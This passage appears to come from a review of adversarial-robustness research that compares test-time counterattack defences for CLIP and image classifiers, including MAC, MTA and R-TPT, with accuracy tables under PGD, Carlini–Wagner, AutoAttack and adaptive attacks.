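One of the nine defences, which cleans images with a generative model (a network that has learned what natural images look like), kept part of its gain. It raised an undefended classifier's accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 33.7%, although the original paper had reported 69.7%. Croce and colleagues didn't test hedge defence or the self-supervised reversal on undefended networks, so the 34.4% that Mao and colleagues obtained on such networks has not been independently checked.

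### The CLIP counterattacks under stronger attacks

Xing and colleagues cite this re-evaluation as a limitation of their method. They outline an attack that takes the counterattack into account but give no results for it. Kim and Um found that a stronger attack removed most of the counterattack's benefit even when it targeted only the bare model. Against 100-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, the counterattack's accuracy averaged 6.8% across ten datasets.

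Their own method, MAC, counterattacks two views of the image, the original and a slightly altered copy, and averages the class scores. It also reverses the rule for when to act. Xing and colleagues push images whose embeddings barely move under noise, whereas MAC pushes a view harder if its embedding moves a lot under another mild alteration. If d is the size of this movement relative to the embedding's length, MAC multiplies the counterattack by

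w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − 0.7)/0.01)).

The value of w rises from 0.12 at d = 0.68 to 0.88 at d = 0.72, almost like a switch. Without the rotations, shifts and changes of scale, MAC's accuracy under attack fell from 45.2% to 6.0%.

Kim and Um compared both counterattacks with MTA, which combines many altered views of an image, and R-TPT, which adjusts the text prompts for each image. The last column gives the results for an attack designed against the complete MAC defence.

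| Defence | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | AutoAttack | Attack designed for MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Counterattack of Xing and colleagues | 56.6% | 6.8% | 42.3% | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| MAC | 58.7% | 45.2% | 47.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| MTA | 60.1% | 25.8% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 29.8% |
| R-TPT | 59.3% | 37.5% | 41.4% | 43.4% | 36.2% |

The earlier counterattack worked well against only one of these attacks, the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0, which stops at the decision boundary. It recovered few labels against PGD. How far each attack pushes inputs past the boundary may not be the only reason for this difference, because the attacks also differ in norm. MAC did about equally well against both.

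MAC lost more than half of its accuracy against the attack designed for it, falling to 17.5%. Kim and Um stress that it still beat the earlier counterattack, but it did worse on the same test than MTA and R-TPT, which had the advantage that the attacker hadn't prepared for them. The 17.5% is also only an upper limit on MAC's accuracy against informed attackers, because a better attack could lower it further. Mao and colleagues had also reported a gain against an attacker who knew their defence, but Croce and colleagues found none.
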